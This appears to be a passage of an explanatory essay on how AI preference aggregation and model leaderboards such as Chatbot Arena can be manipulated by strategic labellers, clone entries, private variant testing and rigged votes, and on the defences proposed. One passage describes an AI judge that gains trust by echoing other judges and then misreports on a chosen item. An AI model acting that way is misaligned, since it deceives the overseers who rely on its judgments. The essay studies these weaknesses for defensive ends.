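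One compromise estimates each labeller's feature weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. To allow for uncertainty, it chooses the model whose worst result across the plausible medians is best. The most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeller, provided the comparisons cover the range of possible models well. With enough labellers and comparisons, the trained model also approaches the best one.

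These guarantees hold only if the developer can change each feature's average level independently. The developer couldn't do this if, for instance, making responses more thorough always made them longer. The labellers' preferences must also fit the weighted-sum model.

A median can fail completely if labellers want as much influence as possible. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) describes such labellers, who report the probability that one response is better than another over many rounds. Under the median rule, only the labeller whose report is the median has any influence in that round. Everyone therefore tries to report the median, and all the reports can settle on the same arbitrary number. Plain averaging keeps each labeller's weight constant, so it never gives more weight to the most accurate one.

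Hao and Duan's alternative reduces each labeller's weight after every round according to the squared error of that labeller's reports. Labellers can best keep their weight by reporting honestly. For example, a labeller who believes that a response has a 70 percent chance of being preferred expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7, but 0.30 from reporting 1. Over time, the average loss per round compared with always following the best labeller becomes negligible.

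The method depends on evidence from outside the panel because it needs to learn which response users preferred. The experiments used randomly generated preferences, and the proof of honesty assumes that labellers care only about their total influence. Someone who wanted to promote a particular response could gain weight by reporting accurately and then lie once in its favour.

Methods that estimate reliability from agreement would be even more vulnerable to this plan. A judge could earn a high weight in AGORA or Dawid–Skene by reporting what it expects the other judges to report, whether or not that is accurate, and then misreport on the one item it wants to influence.

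### Entering extra candidates

Contestants can influence a ranking without persuading any judge to lie, because the Borda winner depends on which candidates compete. If only P and Q compete, P wins, but Q's developer can make Q win by also entering R and S.

P's developer can respond by entering a near-duplicate, P′, which every judge ranks just below P. Q's developer can then do the same with Q′.

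| Candidate set | P | Q | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q | 2 | 1 | P |
| P, Q, R, S | 6 | 7 | Q |
| P, P′, Q, R, S | 9 | 8 | P |
| P, P′, Q, Q′, R, S | 11 | 11 | P and Q tie |

The judges' opinions of P and Q are the same in every row.

Majority comparisons resist these moves because none of the added responses beats P. Ranked Pairs, a majority-based rule that also handles cycles, accepts majority results from the most decisive to the least, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that adding clones does not change which agent Ranked Pairs puts first when the votes are complete. But when its experiments added eight clones to the original eight agents and collected results gradually, ranking errors among the originals generally increased. Clones can therefore make the ranking less accurate by using up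 comparisons.

In this example, P leads on z-scores with or without R and S. But z-scores can be manipulated by adding an item that widens the spread of scores from a judge who favours the rival, as response T did with judge B. An entrant may find it easy to produce something that one reward model scores exceptionally badly.

Taking each judge's mean and standard deviation from a fixed pool would prevent this, but it would also remove the limit of 2.83 on the gap a judge can create. If C's standard deviation were fixed at 16.8, its value for the original four responses, C could give Q 100 and P 0, a gap of almost 6 standard deviations, which is enough to outweigh A and B. A fixed pool therefore also needs a cap on extreme scores to protect against manipulation by judges.

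Near-duplicates can distort the training of reward models too. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that standard Bradley–Terry training is not robust to approximate clones, so adding slight variants of a response can change the rewards of other responses. A weighted version of the training objective is robust if people's preferences change smoothly as responses change. Exact copies are easier to handle because a developer can merge their data, but *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) points out that language models rarely produce the same response twice and are more likely to produce one that swaps an adjective for a synonym.

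### Buying extra chances to be lucky

Entering duplicates can help a contestant even when all judges have the same standards. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* analyses leaderboards that fit a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. Different voters judge each copy of a model, so each copy's score contains different random errors, and the producer benefits from whichever copy does best. If ten producers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10 percent chance of coming first. If one of them enters ten copies instead, its chance rises to 53 percent.

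The researchers also simulated votes, treating the scores on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena) on January 1, 2026 as the models' true quality. Adding one copy raised some models by seven or more places. Many models had similar scores, and the first-ranked model won only 58 percent of its comparisons with the twentieth. Copies helped more in categories with fewer votes per pair.

Their proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each producer to rank its own models. If a model scores higher than one its producer ranked above it, the leaderboard lowers its score to match. Suppose two identical copies score 1052 and 1069. At present, the producer always benefits from the 1069. Under the new rule, it gets 1069 only if it happened to rank that copy first; otherwise both copies get 1052. So the producer does no better on average than with a single copy, apart from a small effect of the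 extra comparisons.

If producers rank their models correctly, the rule also never increases the largest error in the scores. But a company competing for first place among open-weight models might rank its open model above a better closed one, so that an unluckily low score for the closed model cannot lower the open model's score. Applying the correction separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive. Another variant ignores the producer's ranking of two models when there are enough votes to separate them confidently.

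### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena hides the names of the models it compares, so a dishonest voter must first work out which models wrote the responses. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that a classifier could often identify the models from the text of their responses. To avoid corrupting the live leaderboard, they tested the effect of rigged votes on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes.

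An attacker who votes only when the target model appears makes slow progress, since any one model takes part in roughly 1 percent of comparisons. But the Bradley–Terry model estimates all the scores together, so votes between two other models can also change the target's position. When the attacker rigged those votes too, 20,000 rigged votes raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on the target. Smaller gains sometimes needed only hundreds of votes.

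The ten-place figure is for an attacker who can identify every model. When half the comparisons stayed anonymous, the gain for one target fell to between four and six places. Adding 100,000 honest votes during the attack reduced the gain by only about one place.

Defences reduced manipulation but did not stop it. Suspending users who cast the same vote repeatedly removed 80 percent of the gain from a simple attack, but an attacker could vary the votes. Discarding votes that went strongly against past results still left a gain of six or seven places, and would also remove honest votes for an underrated model. Small numbers of votes can matter even without fraud, as the title of *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) indicates.

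### Private testing of many variants

A company can also improve its position by testing many variants privately and publishing only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million Chatbot Arena comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025, and academic laboratories tested none.

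To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Arena replied that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company could still benefit from noise by choosing the copy that scored higher.

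The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues report their simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. In its own analysis, Arena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

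By a rough calculation, luck alone could produce a moderate gain. The scores in Singh and colleagues' experiment had margins of about ±20 points. If those are 95 percent intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points too high. New votes would gradually remove this advantage.

They would not remove the advantage of choosing a variant that Arena's users actually prefer. Arena considers this a benefit, since a leaderboard should help companies find their best models. Singh and colleagues worry that companies will cater to the tastes of Arena's users at the expense of general quality. Private tests also give companies more of those users' prompts to train on.

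The Llama 4 release showed how a contestant's choice of which version to enter can mislead the public. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised for human preference. They promised to add the publicly released version and change their policy.

### What the leaderboard has changed

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026) requires a company that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until it can be retested. A model that Arena tested anonymously keeps a "preliminary" label until enough new votes arrive after release. Arena had first proposed such a label only for cases where a company had tested more than ten models in parallel.

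Arena also publishes a list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had recommended. But it has not adopted their most important recommendations, to publish every private result and to set a fixed limit on private variants. Companies may still test several variants and withdraw them, limited only by Arena's capacity. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. Neither version commits Arena to discarding votes cast before a model's release, so new votes may dilute the effect of a lucky private test without removing it.

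Two other changes make small differences easier to interpret. Arena now shows a range of plausible ranks beside each model's position, based on the confidence intervals. It still sorts models by their exact scores, so a lucky variant can appear above an equally good rival. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. Voters in these comparisons favoured the response on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added terms to its Bradley–Terry model to correct for both biases.
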